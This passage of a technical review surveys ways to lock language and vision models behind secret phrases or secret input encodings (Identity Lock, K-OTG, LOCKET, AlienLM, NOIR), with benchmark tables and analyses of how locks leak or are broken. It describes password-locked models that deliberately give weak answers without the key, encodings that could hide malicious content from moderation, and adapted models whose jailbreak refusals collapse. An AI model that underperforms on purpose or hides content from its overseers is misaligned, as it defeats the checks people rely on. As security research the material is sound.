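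It is less clear how much medical knowledge the medical lock blocks. MMLU includes several medical subjects, such as clinical knowledge and professional medicine, yet the model scores 63.9 with or without the key. The model may have learned to refuse patients' questions but not exam questions, or the evaluation may have compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, which would miss a refusal. In either case, someone without the key might obtain a fair amount of medical knowledge by rephrasing a question as an exam item.

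The leak rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report. Their test on invented authors had 400 protected questions asked without the key and 4,000 questions that the model was supposed to answer. Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of the 400 protected questions (17%), Llama 3 8B about 43 (11%) and Llama 2 13B about 5 (1%). Llama 3 8B also refused nearly 5% of the questions it should have answered. For medicine, all three models leaked on less than 1% of protected questions.

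Liu and colleagues tried to guess the key using random keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and every key failed on every question. This is surprising because the leaks described above needed no key. They conclude that the lock requires an exact match, but they didn't test a key with nine of the ten tokens right. The "EtherealMind" result is a good reason to run that test.

### Adding a switch by hand

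Training gives no guarantee about what the model has learned to treat as the key. Some researchers therefore build part of the switch themselves.

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, trains small models with three keys, one each for general, coding and mathematical work. The training data resemble Identity Lock's, but with a block marker instead of the refusal. Extra serving software also scrambles the model's last internal values when the key is missing. On Llama 3.2 3B, the right key unlocked its role for 93% to 96% of prompts, while a wrong key did so for 3% to 8%. The authorised model's score on GSM8K fell from 94% to 67%, but Khan used only about 20 questions, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The added software also cut generation speed by about 40%. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass this software, but an attacker who has the files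 can.

In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) try to keep personal data in a company's training records from leaking. They train one adapter that reveals the data and another that masks it. A small gating module picks an adapter based only on the first token of the prompt, so later text can't influence the choice. The key is a token missing from the public vocabulary, so nobody can type it with the public tokenizer. In their tests, the module picked the right adapter every time. The design depends on keeping the revealing adapter on a server, because anyone who obtained it could load it without the gate. The system, called LOCKET, is unrelated to the Locket of He, Duddu and Asokan, who have tested password locks against attack.

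The most complete hand-built lock is for image models. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues edit a few weights directly, without training data. They first insert a detector, a neuron whose weights point in a random direction. Ordinary images hardly ever activate this neuron strongly because the space has many dimensions. They then optimise a small patch of pixels to activate it strongly. This patch is the key, which an authorised user pastes into a corner of every image.

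In the simplest version, the detector controls the bias b of the last layer, a list of numbers that the layer adds to its scores for the possible classes. Sutton and colleagues replace b with a random list r, which ruins the predictions. They then connect the detector to the last layer with the weights (b − r)/γ, where γ is the detector's signal when the patch is present. With the patch, the two changes cancel:

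r + γ × (b − r)/γ = b

Without the secret phrase, the signal is zero and the bias stays at r. Sutton and colleagues found that unlocked models performed close to the originals on image classification and object detection.

They also prove a limit on accidental unlocking, which no phrase lock described above has. Suppose the owner runs m sample images without the patch, and n of them push the detector's response above a chosen threshold. The probability that another such image does so is at most

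1 − max over ε > 0 of [ ((m − n)/m − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2mε²)) ]

The limit is 4.3% with no false alarms in 2,000 samples, and would be 0.7% with none in 100,000. The owner can compute the limit without knowing anything else about the images.

The guarantee covers images of the same kind as the samples. It doesn't cover images that an attacker designs to set off the detector, or attempts to remove the lock. Sutton and colleagues argue that an attacker can't recover b without knowing γ, but someone with labelled images could try to fit a new bias, which has only one number per class. Sutton and colleagues recommend combining several detectors and disruptors, and hiding them.

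### Choices for the builder

The phrase should be rare, and the model should respond only to an exact match. Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 allow about 10⁵¹ keys. If the model responds to the first three tokens alone, the number drops to about 2 × 10¹⁵, and if it responds to anything that looks like a key, the length doesn't matter. It is therefore worth including wrong phrases in the refusal data, some of them differing from the key by a single token, and testing the model on wrong phrases it hasn't seen. Ten random tokens are hard to remember, but the company's software can add them to each request. Employees then never need to see the phrase, and a former employee who still has the API credential can't unlock the model with that credential alone.

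Most of these locks make the model refuse requests without the correct phrase. A refusal does not mislead legitimate users who forgot the phrase, and software can detect it easily, but an attacker also learns at once that a guess was wrong. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) instead give weak answers, imitating a less capable model when the password is missing. This hides the lock better, but in medicine or law, an authorised user whose software failed to send the phrase might act on a bad answer without realising that anything was wrong.

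The only direct evidence on how many refusals to include comes from an experiment by Su and colleagues with one Llama model on one XieZhi subset. Accuracy with the phrase was highest when refusals amounted to about 10% of the original dataset. Beyond that, accuracy under the separate strategy declined because each added refusal removed a useful example, and it eventually fell below the tuned baseline. The overlap strategy generally did better and requires only some extra training, so it seems the better default. Ten percent is a starting point, since it wasn't enough to stop GPT-4o mini from answering medical questions. A builder who finds a similar leak should add refusals for the kind of question that leaked and measure both scores again.

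Changing the key is the weakest part of the trained locks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their key is fixed and that it allows only two levels of access. Changing the phrase requires another training run, and if all users share one phrase, the owner can't revoke one person's access. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's method can revoke a key by replacing its token and refitting the small gating module, without retraining the base model or the adapters. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* describes giving each client a separate lock and bounds the risk that two clients' keys overlap. For random detectors in d dimensions, the chance that their similarity exceeds θ is below e^(−dθ²/2). With 1,000 dimensions and a threshold of 0.3, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

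None of this helps with copies that people have already downloaded, because the old key will always unlock them. Fine-tuning can also bring out the locked behaviour without a key, as El Feghali and colleagues note, so an attacker with the weights may not need one.

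## How secret input encodings work

A secret input encoding disguises the entire request, unlike a secret phrase, which leaves the rest of the request in plain English. The model learns the encoding in training, and software on the user's machine encodes each prompt and decodes each reply.

### The precedent in images

MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, trained image classifiers on pictures altered with a key. Their software splits each picture into small square blocks and changes every block in the same way. In one variant, the key is a random string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each pixel value in a block. Wherever the key has a one, the software subtracts the value from 255, so 200 becomes 55.

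A block of 4 by 4 pixels with three colour channels has 48 values, which allows 2⁴⁸ keys, or about 280 trillion. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the locked classifier was 72.6% accurate with the correct key, compared with 73.7% for an ordinary classifier. The locked classifier's accuracy averaged 0.7% with wrong keys and was 0.4% on unaltered pictures.

Other settings gave little protection because the classifier worked almost as well without the right key. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the key has 768 digits, too many to guess. But on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories), the classifier scored 92.7% with the right key, 88.3% with wrong keys and 89.0% on unaltered pictures.

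MaungMaung and Kiya also searched for keys by trial and error. Their attack starts from a random key, swaps two of its elements and keeps the swap if the classifier becomes more accurate. A 48-element key has only 1,128 pairs to try. Against a variant that encrypts selected pixel values and also has 2⁴⁸ keys, the search reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 18% for random keys and 92% for the correct key. A search like this works when a partly correct key gives partly correct results, because the attacker can see which changes help. The search reached only 26% against a variant that shuffles the pixels in each block.

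### One sentence in five codes

Text encodings differ mainly in the unit they replace. The table shows encodings of "Please rotate the AWS access key", a request to replace a password for Amazon's cloud service. The last row comes from Kim and Kang, the cipher row is an exact encoding, and the other rows are made-up examples.

| Encoding | What the software replaces | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
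| Word substitution | Words on a private list | Please oil the garden gate hinge |
| Character-level cipher | Each letter, moved 13 places in the alphabet | Cyrnfr ebgngr gur NJF npprff xrl |
| Encrypted token identifiers | Each token, by a scrambled code | 7c1e 04ba f93d 5a20 e16b 88d4 |
| Random token bijection | Each token, by an unrelated one | violin }; Tuesday ferment 408 Oslo |
| AlienLM's token bijection | Each token, by a related one | Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue |

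A company can set up word substitution with just a spreadsheet listing each word and its replacement. But the list has to include "rotates" and "rotated" as well as "rotate", and any word missing from it, such as a customer's name, reaches the model unchanged.

A character-level cipher can encode any text with a very short key, but it disrupts tokenization. The tokenizer probably has a single token for "access" but has to split its encoded form, "npprff", into several short pieces. The model then can't use what it has learned about the token "access" and must work out the word from fragments. Kim and Kang trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a cipher of this kind, and the models still scored at about the level of guessing. Some models can learn character codes, however. Kim and Kang also cite work in which language models learned letter codes from examples in the prompt.

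Replacing whole tokens avoids this problem because the encoded text has the same number of units in the same order. In *SentinelLMs*, Mishra, Li and Deo use a passkey to hash each token into a code that is hard to reverse. They shuffle the vocabulary and transform the embedding table to match, then fine-tune the model on encrypted text. Transforming the embeddings removes exact matches with rows in the public model's table, which a provider could otherwise use to work out the shuffle.

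The experiments tested the method only on encoder models such as BERT, which label or classify text. These models don't write replies, so the client has nothing to decode. With a model that generates text, the client would also need a table for turning encrypted tokens back into words.

The method requires access to the weights because it involves editing the embedding table. Kim and Kang also report results for a method they label "SentinelLM", but this is their own substitute, which uses a random token bijection and does not edit the table. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the original method performs.

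### How AlienLM chooses its swaps

AlienLM is a token bijection designed for customers who can't see the model's weights. It swaps tokens in pairs, except for special tokens such as the one that marks the end of a text.

A good partner should look different from the original token, so that people can't read the text, but have a similar meaning, so that the model can learn the code. Kim and Kang score each possible pair of tokens i and j as

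S(i, j) = edit distance − μ × embedding distance

The edit distance is the number of letters to insert, delete or change to turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings, so it is close to 0 for tokens with similar meanings. The weight μ is 1 by default.

For "come", the scores of three candidates are:

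- "comes": 1/5 − 0.08 = 0.12
- "world": 4/5 − 0.60 = 0.20
- "here": 3/4 − 0.20 = 0.55

"Comes" is too easy to recognise and "world" is too distant in meaning, so "here" is the best choice. In the AlienLM paper's toy example, "world" scores best, but only because the example uses the raw number of edits and doubles the weight on embedding distance.

The program finds each token's 100 nearest neighbours by embedding and scores only those pairs, because scoring every pair in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take too long. It then goes through the vocabulary and pairs each unpaired token with the best partner still available. At the end it pairs any leftover tokens arbitrarily. The process takes less than 20 minutes.

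The customer can't see the embeddings of a model behind an API, so Kim and Kang take them from another open model, called a proxy. For example, they used Qwen 2.5 to choose swaps for Llama 3. If the proxy's vocabulary lacks a token, they split the token into pieces that the proxy has and average the pieces' embeddings. This works because tokens that are similar in one language model tend to be similar in others, and the proxy's embeddings worked almost as well as the target's own.

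A random mapping gives the model much more to unlearn than one that swaps similar tokens. It might replace "16" with "violin" and "17" with "Oslo", so the model would have to learn from scratch that these words stand for neighbouring numbers. AlienLM replaces "16" with "116" and "18" with "181", which the model already treats as numbers. Llama 3 8B solved twice as many GSM8K problems with AlienLM's swaps as with random ones.

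### Encoding, training and access to the weights

If τ is the tokenizer and f is the secret mapping of token numbers, the client encodes a prompt x and decodes a reply y as follows:

E(x) = τ⁻¹(f(τ(x)))

D(y) = τ⁻¹(f⁻¹(τ(y)))

The software splits the text into tokens, looks up each token's partner in a table and joins the partners into new text. Decoding uses the same table in reverse. Each lookup takes well under a millisecond.

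Kim and Kang's proof that decoding always recovers the original exactly assumes that the tokenizer will split the encoded text into the tokens the client intended, which isn't guaranteed. If the encoding puts "key" directly before "Value", the tokenizer may merge them into the single token "keyValue", and the model and the decoder will both receive a different sequence from the one intended. A client avoids this problem if it can send token numbers instead of text, as it can with an open-weight model on its own hardware.

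AlienLM changes a share ρ of the vocabulary. At ρ = 1 it changes every token except the special ones. At ρ = 0.6, the example sentence becomes "Please rotate the jaws accessibility key", and at ρ = 0.4, "This rotate the AWS accessories key". Lower values make the code easier for the model to learn and easier for people to read. The software has to pair the selected tokens with each other. If it replaced a selected token with an unselected one, both would have the same code, which nobody could decode.

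Kim and Kang suggest using ρ to encode only sensitive content, but their experiments select tokens at random. At ρ = 0.4, the encoding hides "Please" but leaves "AWS" unencoded. A customer who wants to protect names and passwords would have to choose the tokens deliberately.

To teach the model the code, the client encodes the prompts and answers of an ordinary training set and uploads only the encoded versions. Kim and Kang used 300,000 general instructions and 150,000 reasoning examples. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took less than 12 hours on four A100 processors and cost roughly $100 to $150 at cloud prices.

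The client can carry out these steps without the target model's weights, using the model's public tokenizer, the embeddings of another open model and a service that accepts text for fine-tuning. But the reported results all come from open-weight models, and Kim and Kang describe updating all the weights on their own processors. A commercial service might train only a small adapter, which may not learn a new vocabulary as well as full fine-tuning does. It might also reject training data that its safety filters can't read. Kim and Kang warn that people could use the method to hide malicious content from moderation.

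### Why a huge key space can mislead

There are 128,000! ways to renumber a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a number about 598,000 digits long. Only swapping tokens in pairs shortens the number to about 299,000 digits. Also limiting each token to 100 possible partners shortens it to at most about 128,000 digits, ignoring tokens left unpaired. Even the smallest of these numbers is far too large to search.

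In practice, the number of keys also depends on how the software generates the mapping. Kim and Kang give each customer a different key by using a seed, a number that determines how the program randomly splits the vocabulary into groups before pairing tokens within each group. Mappings from different seeds shared less than 1.5% of their entries. But an attacker who knows the method needs to guess only the seed. A 32-bit seed allows about 4 billion keys, so a real system should use a much longer random one. The simpler version behind the main results appears to have no random step, so anyone with the same vocabulary, proxy and settings could presumably rebuild that mapping.

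Attackers can also exploit patterns that survive the encoding, however many keys are possible. AlienLM always replaces a given token with the same partner, so the partner of a common token is just as common. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the same weakness in AloePri, which also uses a fixed secret permutation of tokens. AloePri's encoded text is a substitution cipher that keeps the token frequencies of the original.

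The AloePri report considers two attacks. The simpler one counts tokens in similar public text and matches them to encoded tokens by frequency. The other replaces each encoded token with its frequency rank and trains a language model to turn sequences of ranks into plain text. Ranks don't depend on the key. Under any key, both uses of "the" in "the dog saw the cat" get the same code, and over a long text that code will be among the most frequent. The trained model can therefore attack text encoded with a key that wasn't used in training.

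Reusing a secret is even more dangerous if the attacker can choose the input. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a system that hides a model's stored intermediate results by shuffling them in blocks. The attacker submits text that repeats one token many times, groups the protected results and uses them to work out the secret transformation. The attacker doesn't have to search through the b! possible orders of a block of b results.

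### Attempts to recover AlienLM's key

Kim and Kang attacked their own encoding, giving the attacker different amounts of information. The attacker always knew the public vocabulary, and in the tests below it also knew which tokenizer the client used. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches the original, from 0 to 100. Kim and Kang treat 25 to 40 as the range needed for basic comprehension.

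| What the attacker has | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Match token frequencies with public text | Under 0.01% of tokens |
| 20 passages with their encodings | Ask GPT-5.1 to translate | BLEU 11.6 |
| A large set of passages with their encodings | Train a translation model | BLEU 11.4 |
| 1,000 passages with their encodings | Infer the tokens that don't appear in them | About 0.2% of tokens |
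| 1,000 passages pooled from users with one key | Match tokens statistically | 6.05% of tokens |
| 1,000 passages pooled from users with three keys | Match tokens statistically | 4.40% of tokens |
| The adapted weights | Match each token to its nearest embedding | 0.11% of tokens |

Kim and Kang give a reasonable explanation for why frequency matching did poorly. Five letters make up more than 40% of English text, so a letter cipher is easy to break. Among 128,000 tokens, a few are very common but most are rare, and the rare ones are hard to tell apart because their frequencies are similar.

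However, the share of vocabulary entries recovered understates the leak. If the test covered the full vocabulary, 0.01% would be about a dozen tokens, and the dozen most common words make up roughly a quarter of ordinary English. Those words reveal little by themselves, but they show where phrases begin and end, which helps an attacker guess the rest.

The result for 1,000 leaked passages is more misleading. Each encoded token stands in the same position as the original, so the attacker can read the code for every token that appears in the passages. The passages contained 19,673 different tokens, which is only 15% of the vocabulary but probably includes most of the tokens that people use regularly. The 0.2% figure measures how well the attacker could guess the remaining tokens. An attacker could look up the codes they already have and probably read most of a new message.

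The same is true of the translation test. Judging by the number of training steps, the translation model saw about 26,000 passages. A plain lookup table built from them would almost certainly have done better. With one shared key, the pooled attack recovered 6.05% of tokens from 1,000 passages but only 2.15% from 10,000. More passages shouldn't make an attack less effective, so these numbers probably reflect a poor attack and don't show how much a competent attacker could recover.

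AlienLM's choice of related tokens creates another weakness. An attacker who knows the method can list the 100 most likely originals for most tokens, then use a language model to pick the combination that makes sense. Kim and Kang note that the right token sometimes appears among the leading candidates in their test on the weights, but argue that even three candidates per token would leave too many possible mappings to enumerate. An attacker who uses context doesn't need to enumerate them, and Kim and Kang don't report trying such an attack.

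A person can also sometimes guess the subject of an encoded input without decoding any tokens. For example, "Bitte Rotation a Laws accessibility keyValue" contains the German for "please", the letters "aws" and the words "Rotation" and "key". A measure that counts only exact matches would miss this leak.

### Ordinary text in an adapted model

Kim and Kang's aim with AlienLM was privacy, and they didn't measure how an adapted model responds when an unauthorised user types plain English. AlienLM's ability to deny access is therefore unproven.

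A secret encoding may not deny much to someone who doesn't know it, partly because training does not penalize the model for answering plain English. Kim and Kang also trained one model on five different mappings, and it could work with each, though less well than a model trained on a single mapping. A model can evidently learn more than one meaning for the same token, so the plain English meaning might survive as one of them.

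The swaps themselves may help the outsider. Because they work in both directions, a model that has learned the code should read the plain word "access" as the code for "accessibility", so it would read a plain request as a garbled one on nearly the same subject. Numbers would be distorted more, since the model might read "16" as "116". Lowering ρ weakens denial further, because more of the outsider's words keep their ordinary meaning. A random mapping would probably keep outsiders out more effectively, but it would make the model much less capable for authorised users.

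MaungMaung and Kiya found the settings that failed by testing their image classifiers both on unaltered pictures and with wrong keys. If similar tests showed that an AlienLM-adapted model still worked well for outsiders, the developer could train it to reject ordinary text by adding plain-English prompts with refusals to the training data, as in a secret-phrase lock. Kim and Kang don't try this.

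Even a perfect result would protect only what the customer's training added, because anyone can download the original Llama 3 and use it in plain English. Blocking plain-English use of the customer's model matters if the encoded training data also taught it something valuable, such as a company's private procedures.

### NOIR: a private vocabulary and private outer layers

*NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) hides prompts and generated code from a cloud provider by giving the customer part of the model. In the paper's experiments, the customer runs the first layer and the last four, and the provider runs the rest. The customer's machine turns the prompt into embeddings, passes them through the first layer and sends the resulting vectors to the provider. The provider runs its layers on these vectors and sends back new ones, which the customer's last layers use to produce the next token.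 No readable text leaves the customer's machine, but the two sides must exchange vectors again for every new token.

Splitting the model isn't enough, because the provider has the complete public model and can feed the customer's vectors through its own layers and then through the original last layers. With no further defence, this attack and related ones recovered the gist of 99% of the generated programs. Fine-tuning the customer's layers and keeping them secret did not change that figure.

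Nguyen and colleagues add two defences. One is a private tokenizer, which gives every token a random number that only the customer knows. During fine-tuning, the provider receives gradients, which it uses to adjust its layers and could otherwise use to work out which tokens the customer was training on. Because it doesn't know the private numbering, it reconstructs the wrong words.

The other defence alters the embeddings. For each of an embedding's 4,096 values, the software either keeps the value or takes the corresponding value from another token, favouring similar ones. It does this once for the whole vocabulary, so a token always has the same altered embedding. A privacy budget ε sets the amount of change. For any two tokens t and t′ and any possible altered embedding O,

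Pr[t becomes O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[t′ becomes O]

A small ε makes tokens hard to tell apart. At ε = 1, attacks recovered the gist of about 7% of prompts, compared with up to 96% without the defences. Attacks on the generated programs failed almost completely.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker at the ε = 13 that Nguyen and colleagues use for some of their best results, because e¹³ is about 442,000. An attacker who starts with no idea which of 32,000 tokens is the right one could, as far as the guarantee goes, identify it with a probability of up to

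e^ε / (e^ε + 32,000 − 1) = 93%

At ε = 1, the limit is below 0.01%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with ε = 13 and a larger vocabulary, the chance of recovering the gist of a 200-token prompt is less than 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹. But their formula appears to count only one of the vast number of sets of tokens the attacker could get right, so the measured attacks are better evidence of NOIR's privacy than this bound.

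NOIR should resist frequency analysis better than AlienLM because its first layer mixes each token with the ones before it. The same word produces different vectors in different sentences, so the provider can't simply count repetitions. In one test, frequency analysis recovered only six tokens, including "Write", "Python" and "function". All six came from the fixed instruction at the start of every prompt.

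An ordinary fine-tuning API can't support this arrangement, because the customer needs the outer layers of an open-weight model, a graphics processor to train them and a provider willing to exchange vectors and gradients. Nguyen and colleagues also assume, as AlienLM does, that attackers can't query the customer's encoder. They don't test whether NOIR keeps outsiders from using the model. The provider keeps all the original layers and can still run the public model on ordinary text.

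## What input encodings cost on standard benchmarks

Kim and Kang tested several input encodings on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B. Their best encoding, AlienLM, lowered authorised users' average score over seven benchmarks by 8 to 13 points. A random token bijection usually lowered scores far more, and a character-level cipher reduced them to near chance.

### The AlienLM comparison

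Kim and Kang compared AlienLM with the unmodified model running on ordinary text and with three other setups. In "Substitution", the unmodified model gets AlienLM-encoded text without any training on it. In "ROT13-ASCII", the model trains on text encoded with a character-level cipher that covers letters, digits and punctuation. In "SentinelLM", it trains on text encoded with a random token bijection.

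The trained versions all used the same number of passes, steps and examples per batch. They were trained on text from Magpie, a collection of prompts and answers written by language models.

These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The last two columns apply the earlier formulas to AlienLM, with the unmodified model as the reference.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Encoded, no training | Character cipher | Random bijection | AlienLM | Authorised loss (points) | Chance-corrected retention |
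|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.3 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 29.9 | 46.6 | 20.8 | 51% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1 | 26.4 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 72.1 | 12.0 | 80% |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 15.1 | 56% |
| HellaSwag | 57.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 38.5 | 47.9 | 9.2 | 71% |
| WinoGrande | 74.4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 55.1 | 61.5 | 12.9 | 47% |
| TruthfulQA | 35.3 | 25.8 | 20.9 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
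| GSM8K | 75.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 12.8 | 83% |
| Average | 64.8 | 24.8 | 23.3 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 11.9 | 70% |

Kim and Kang say that AlienLM keeps over 81% of the original performance. After correcting for guessing, it keeps 70% with Llama, 72% with Gemma, 77% with Qwen 14B and 80% with Qwen 7B.

Even these figures are too favourable for a real lock, because the version of AlienLM behind them appears to have no random key. With mappings generated from five different seeds, Llama averaged 50.95, a loss of 13.8 points and a corrected retention of 66%. A single model trained to serve all five keys averaged only 41.26, and its MMLU score of 28.4 was close to guessing. A company that wants a separate key for each customer would have to train a model for each key or accept a loss of over 23 points.

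### Which tasks lose most

In the next table, each cell gives the unmodified model's score, then AlienLM's, then the random bijection's.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.5 / 57.9 / 23.0 | 78.8 / 65.4 / 23.0 | 71.9 / 54.7 / 45.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 83.8 / 73.1 / 35.5 | 90.4 / 79.2 / 62.5 | 89.4 / 75.0 / 61.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.5 / 49.2 / 21.2 | 71.2 / 53.2 / 42.3 | 69.2 / 48.8 / 41.8 |
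| HellaSwag | 59.7 / 48.4 / 31.8 | 71.6 / 50.5 / 43.4 | 60.7 / 50.7 / 45.4 |
| WinoGrande | 63.8 / 63.7 / 49.4 | 73.7 / 66.5 / 61.5 | 74.6 / 60.9 / 58.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 / 33.8 / 32.0 | 55.9 / 38.9 / 34.4 | 43.8 / 35.5 / 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.1 / 75.2 / 25.3 | 72.9 / 80.7 / 73.1 | 74.8 / 70.8 / 65.7 |
| Average | 65.6 / 57.3 / 31.2 | 73.5 / 62.1 / 48.6 | 69.2 / 56.6 / 50.2 |

The encodings rank in the same order for every model. AlienLM scored higher than the random bijection in all 28 comparisons, though its average lead ranged from 6 points with Gemma to 26 with Qwen 7B. The character cipher and the untrained model had average scores of 23 to 26, and no model solved any GSM8K problems in the character cipher.

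The ranking of tasks by points lost is less consistent across models. With AlienLM, the four models lost an average of 17 points on MMLU, 15 on ARC-Challenge, 13 on HellaSwag, 12 on ARC-Easy, 10 on TruthfulQA, 8 on WinoGrande and 2 on GSM8K. But Qwen 14B lost the most on HellaSwag, and Qwen 7B lost nothing measurable on WinoGrande.

The small loss on GSM8K is suspect. Both Qwen models scored higher in the encoding than they originally had in plain English, and the unmodified 14B model did no better than the 7B one. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of unusual tokenisation, reports 87.3% on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, 14 points above Kim and Kang's reference score. Kim and Kang may have used a different version of the model, another prompt or stricter answer extraction. Against a reference of 87.3, AlienLM's 75.2 would be a loss of 12 points, much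 like Llama's.

### Losses outside the seven benchmarks

Llama's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA barely changed, but the share of its written answers that an automatic measure matched to the truthful references fell from 46% to 39%. For Qwen 7B, that share fell from 51% to 38%, and the answers became noticeably shorter.

Losses were generally larger on long documents. Qwen 7B had the smallest average loss on the seven benchmarks, yet its score for summarising government reports halved, from 0.317 to 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's fell from 0.281 to 0.228 and Gemma's from 0.256 to 0.188. On questions about research papers, Llama's score nearly doubled, while Qwen's and Gemma's fell by about half. The training sequences were at most 2,048 tokens long, which might explain some of the losses, but Kim and Kang didn't test longer ones.

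The adapted models were also less safe. On eight safety benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, Llama's average dropped from 70 to 42 and Gemma's from 56 to 39. On harmful requests written as jailbreaks, Llama's score fell from 80.5 to 7.4. The encoding may not be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals and these tests have no fine-tuned baseline. A company deploying such a model would probably still need to repeat the safety training in the encoding.

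### How much of the loss comes from the encoding

The main results have no tuned baseline, but an appendix gives one for Llama 3 8B. Kim and Kang label it "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), and it is presumably the same model trained on the same examples in plain text. They also tried the random bijection with access to the weights, which let them align the embedding table with the new numbering.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
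|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.8 |
| Tuned baseline | 63.7 | 76.1 | 62.4 |
| Random bijection, embedding table aligned | 63.7 | 74.5 | 62.4 |
| AlienLM, swaps chosen using Llama's own output table | 51.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |
| AlienLM, swaps chosen using Qwen's output table | 49.4 | 63.1 | 53.3 |
| Random bijection, embedding table left alone | 29.9 | 31.1 | 37.0 |

AlienLM's average is 0.4 points higher here than in the main results because the appendix gives an MMLU score of 49.4 instead of 46.6, without explanation. Of the 11.5-point loss in the appendix, 2.3 points come from fine-tuning and 9.1 from the encoding (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). On GSM8K, fine-tuning caused no loss and the encoding caused a 13-point loss. The encoding could therefore have lowered the Qwen models' GSM8K scores by a similar amount despite their overall gains, but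 nobody has published fine-tuned baselines for them.

Random renumbering lowers scores by 25 points if the embedding table is left unchanged, but by almost nothing if someone edits the table to match. So AlienLM's remaining loss comes largely from working through a fine-tuning API. Only 1.8 points of that loss come from having to choose the swaps with another model's output table. A developer who has the weights can avoid the loss from using the API, although disguising the edited table from attackers could also lower scores.

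### Share of vocabulary, training data and model size

Encoding only part of the vocabulary reduces the loss fairly steadily. Kim and Kang report these scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Share of vocabulary encoded | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | Loss against tuned baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.2 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 57.3 | 70.1 | 57.7 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 54.0 | 65.8 | 55.7 | 6.8 |
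| 80% | 52.0 | 66.1 | 54.7 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 49.4 | 63.1 | 53.3 | 9.1 |

The paper says that every benchmark improved with each reduction, but the GSM8K score was slightly better at 80% than at 60%, and the TruthfulQA score moved up and down. The percentages count vocabulary entries, not how often those entries appear in a document. A random selection that includes "the" and the comma changes much more of a document than one that misses them, so a different 20% of the vocabulary could give a different result.

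To see how much data the training needs, Kim and Kang used 50,000, 150,000 or all 450,000 examples, with the same number of steps each time. Llama's averages were 45.4, 50.6 and 51.8. Two thirds of the improvement from 150,000 to 450,000 examples came from GSM8K, while MMLU didn't improve. Halfway through its single pass over the full set, the model had seen more distinct examples than the 150,000-example model ever did, but it averaged only 48.6. Repeated practice seems to matter at least as much as variety. (The scoring in this experiment probably differed from the main one, since Llama's HellaSwag score in the encoding was higher than the unmodified model's in the main results.)

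The kind of training data also affects the scores. When the training set contained no mathematics or code, GSM8K fell from 55.5 to 41.7 and the average of two programming tests fell from 37.4 to 25.0, while the other benchmarks hardly changed. Adding 150,000 mathematics and coding examples raised GSM8K to 60.6 and the programming average to 40.8, but training on mathematics and code alone left MMLU at 28.7. A builder should therefore include encoded examples of every kind of task the model will do. The programming tests have no plain-text scores, so AlienLM's authorised loss on code is unknown.

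Only the two Qwen models allow a fair comparison of sizes. With the random bijection, the average rose from 31.2 at 7 billion parameters to 48.6 at 14 billion, and GSM8K rose from 25 to 73. The larger model was evidently much better at learning an arbitrary code. With AlienLM, though, the authorised loss grew from 8.3 to 11.4 points, because the larger model started from a higher score.

### Why encoded text costs accuracy

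The best-tested cause is that a model's knowledge depends on the embeddings it learned in pretraining. The model learned to connect facts about Paris with the embedding for "Paris". If the encoding replaces "Paris" with "violin", fine-tuning has to rebuild those connections or teach the early layers to translate. The experiment with the aligned embedding table supports this explanation, because the same kind of random code did almost no harm once each token had a suitable embedding.

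Scores fall most on MMLU, perhaps because it tests the most facts, but the drop may overstate how much knowledge the model loses. With the random bijection, Qwen 14B solved 73% of GSM8K problems but scored only 23% on MMLU. A model that can read encoded word problems that well should do better than guessing on school and university subjects. It may have failed to connect the encoded option letters with the options, since always picking the same letter would produce about this score.

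The effect of encoding numbers has been only partly tested. Llama solved twice as many GSM8K problems with AlienLM as with random swaps, but the two encodings differ for every kind of word, so numbers may not explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues tested number format more directly, without a secret code. Llama 3.1 normally splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When they grouped the digits from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

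A token bijection keeps variable names consistent, so in Kim and Kang's example "s_list" always becomes "productList". But it also replaces brackets, operators and indentation, which may explain the loss of accuracy on code. Nobody has tested this by encoding only the words in a program, leaving its punctuation unchanged, and measuring how much accuracy improves.

#### Longer sequences

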